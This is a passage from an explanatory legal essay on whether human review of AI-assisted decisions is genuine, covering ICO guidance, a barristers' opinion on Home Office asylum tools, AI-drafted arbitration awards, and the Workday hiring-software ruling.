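Even a complete log is much stronger evidence that a review didn't happen than that one did. Many of the medical students in the prescribing experiment opened the right drug entry and still missed the danger. Officers who know that clicks count as evidence may also click on links they don't read. Recording times would reveal the worst cases, since someone who opens all 14 links in two minutes averages less than nine seconds on each.

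According to the ICO's earlier guidance, reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not routinely apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A short note of the officer's own view, written before she sees the draft, would be better evidence of genuine assessment than any number of clicks. The note should mention the main evidence on each side, because either Ana or Clara could write "I reviewed the file and agree".

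### The legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools

A human can make a decision that is still unlawful. This is the main argument that the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson make against the Home Office's interview summariser and policy search tool in Open Rights Group's legal opinion *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). They think caseworkers do not appear to be delegating their decisions to the tools, though this could change depending on how caseworkers use them. Their objections mostly concern what caseworkers may overlook and what applicants don't know.

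| Ground | Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | Applicants should know about the AI and see its summaries | Not telling them is likely to be unlawful |
| Data protection | Personal data must be accurate, and people must be able to see and correct it | A breach if summaries are wrong, or if applicants can't learn of them or see them |
| Relevant evidence | Caseworkers must consider the evidence themselves | A significant risk if they rely on summaries that leave things out |
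| Errors of fact | A false summary can lead to a false finding | A significant risk |
| Duty of inquiry | The department must investigate accuracy, bias and alternatives | A significant risk of breach if it does not |
| Ban on torture and ill-treatment | Claims need a rigorous assessment | Unlikely to be met without safeguards |
| Equality duty | The department must consider the effect on protected groups | Unclear without a published assessment |

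The ground about relevant evidence addresses the weakness in Beth's review, which is that she never saw the consultant's letter. The barristers argue that it isn't enough for a tool to have taken evidence into account if the person deciding has not properly considered it herself. They also cite case law requiring an asylum decision to show that the official considered every factor that might favour the applicant. If a similar rule applied to disability claims, missing the letter would leave Beth's refusal open to challenge, however carefully she read the other evidence.

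The Home Office says the tools "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". It told one freedom of information requester that the summary is an additional aid and that caseworkers must still review the full transcript. It gave this as a reason for not telling applicants about the summariser.

The barristers accept that the tools cannot legally replace part of the process, but suspect that they sometimes do in practice, since fully checking every summary would leave little time saved. The department cannot answer this just by repeating that its caseworkers must read everything. The barristers want technical measures that make caseworkers view the source material, and an audit trail of each step. They acknowledge that making someone open a document does not ensure she fully considers it.

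The barristers relied on public information, and parts of their opinion may need correcting. They say they found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material, but they also quote the department's statement that caseworkers must review the full transcript. They assume that the search tool gives no references, but it does, according to the Home Office's evaluation. Neither point affects their argument that applicants should know about the summaries and be able to correct them.

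The barristers also compare the tools with the government's AI Playbook and find serious shortcomings. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office later confirmed, in reply to a parliamentary question, that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place before the government published the Playbook in February 2025, but the rollouts came afterwards. The admission is embarrassing for the department but may not matter much in court, because the barristers think there is probably no direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole.

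The campaign group Open Rights Group titled its announcement *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, but the barristers' firmest conclusion is narrower and concerns the failure to tell applicants about the use of AI. The opinion is legal advice that the group commissioned, and it does not bind anyone as a court ruling would. Open Rights Group says the opinion opens the way for applicants to bring challenges.

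### Whether an AI-drafted award is an improper delegation

Parties to an arbitration choose someone to decide their dispute, and she can't normally hand that task to anyone else. A losing party might argue that an arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award has done exactly this. The law firm Akin Gump, in its article *International Arbitration* (2026), describes three forms the objection could take:

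- The arbitrator exceeded her powers by using AI to reach the award.
- The award was not "made by arbitrators", a phrase from the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards.
- Enforcing the award would violate the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect.

The American Arbitration Association has a good answer to the first objection, because both parties must agree to use its AI Arbitrator. But the process they agree to has a human arbitrator review and revise the draft. If the arbitrator signs the draft without reading it, the losing party could say it never consented to that.

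The second objection seems weaker. The treaty's phrase comes from a provision meant to extend the term "arbitral awards" to those made by permanent arbitral bodies as well as by arbitrators appointed for one case. It doesn't specify how much of an award the arbitrator must write. The third objection is the hardest to predict, since public policy varies between countries and the parties' consent doesn't bind a foreign court.

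Any of this would be difficult to prove. A party challenging an award usually has to prove its case, whereas an organisation under the GDPR must be able to demonstrate its own compliance. The parties also never see the AI Arbitrator's draft. A log of what the arbitrator opened and changed would help, if a court could obtain it. The AI Act's high-risk list covers some tools used in dispute resolution, and organisations that use them will have to keep logs, but those duties are also postponed until December 2027. A party that proved its case might get the award set aside but would probably have no claim against the arbitrator, because the association's rules exclude arbitrators' liability.

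Akin Gump presents these objections as risks, not as rulings on the AI Arbitrator. But the Canadian decision that Law360 reported set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, so an objection of this general kind can succeed.

### The Workday ruling

A similar case in the United States concerns hiring software made by Workday. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with the software, and every company rejected him. Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions, a defence similar to SCHUFA's.

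On 22 June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let Mobley's case proceed, according to Montgomery. Workday must answer claims that its tools screened out applicants in violation of California civil-rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly by using signs of disability such as gaps in work history. The judge had already allowed a claim that a supplier can share liability when an employer hands part of its hiring to the supplier's tools.

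Unlike the claimant in SCHUFA, Mobley doesn't have to show that a decision was solely automated, because discrimination law can also apply to human decisions. Even a genuine review by the employer therefore doesn't automatically protect Workday. But if recruiters examined the rejected applications carefully and often disagreed with the software, Mobley would find it harder to show that the software caused the rejections.

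The ruling only allows the claims to go forward. Mobley still has to prove that the tools discriminated and that Workday is legally responsible.
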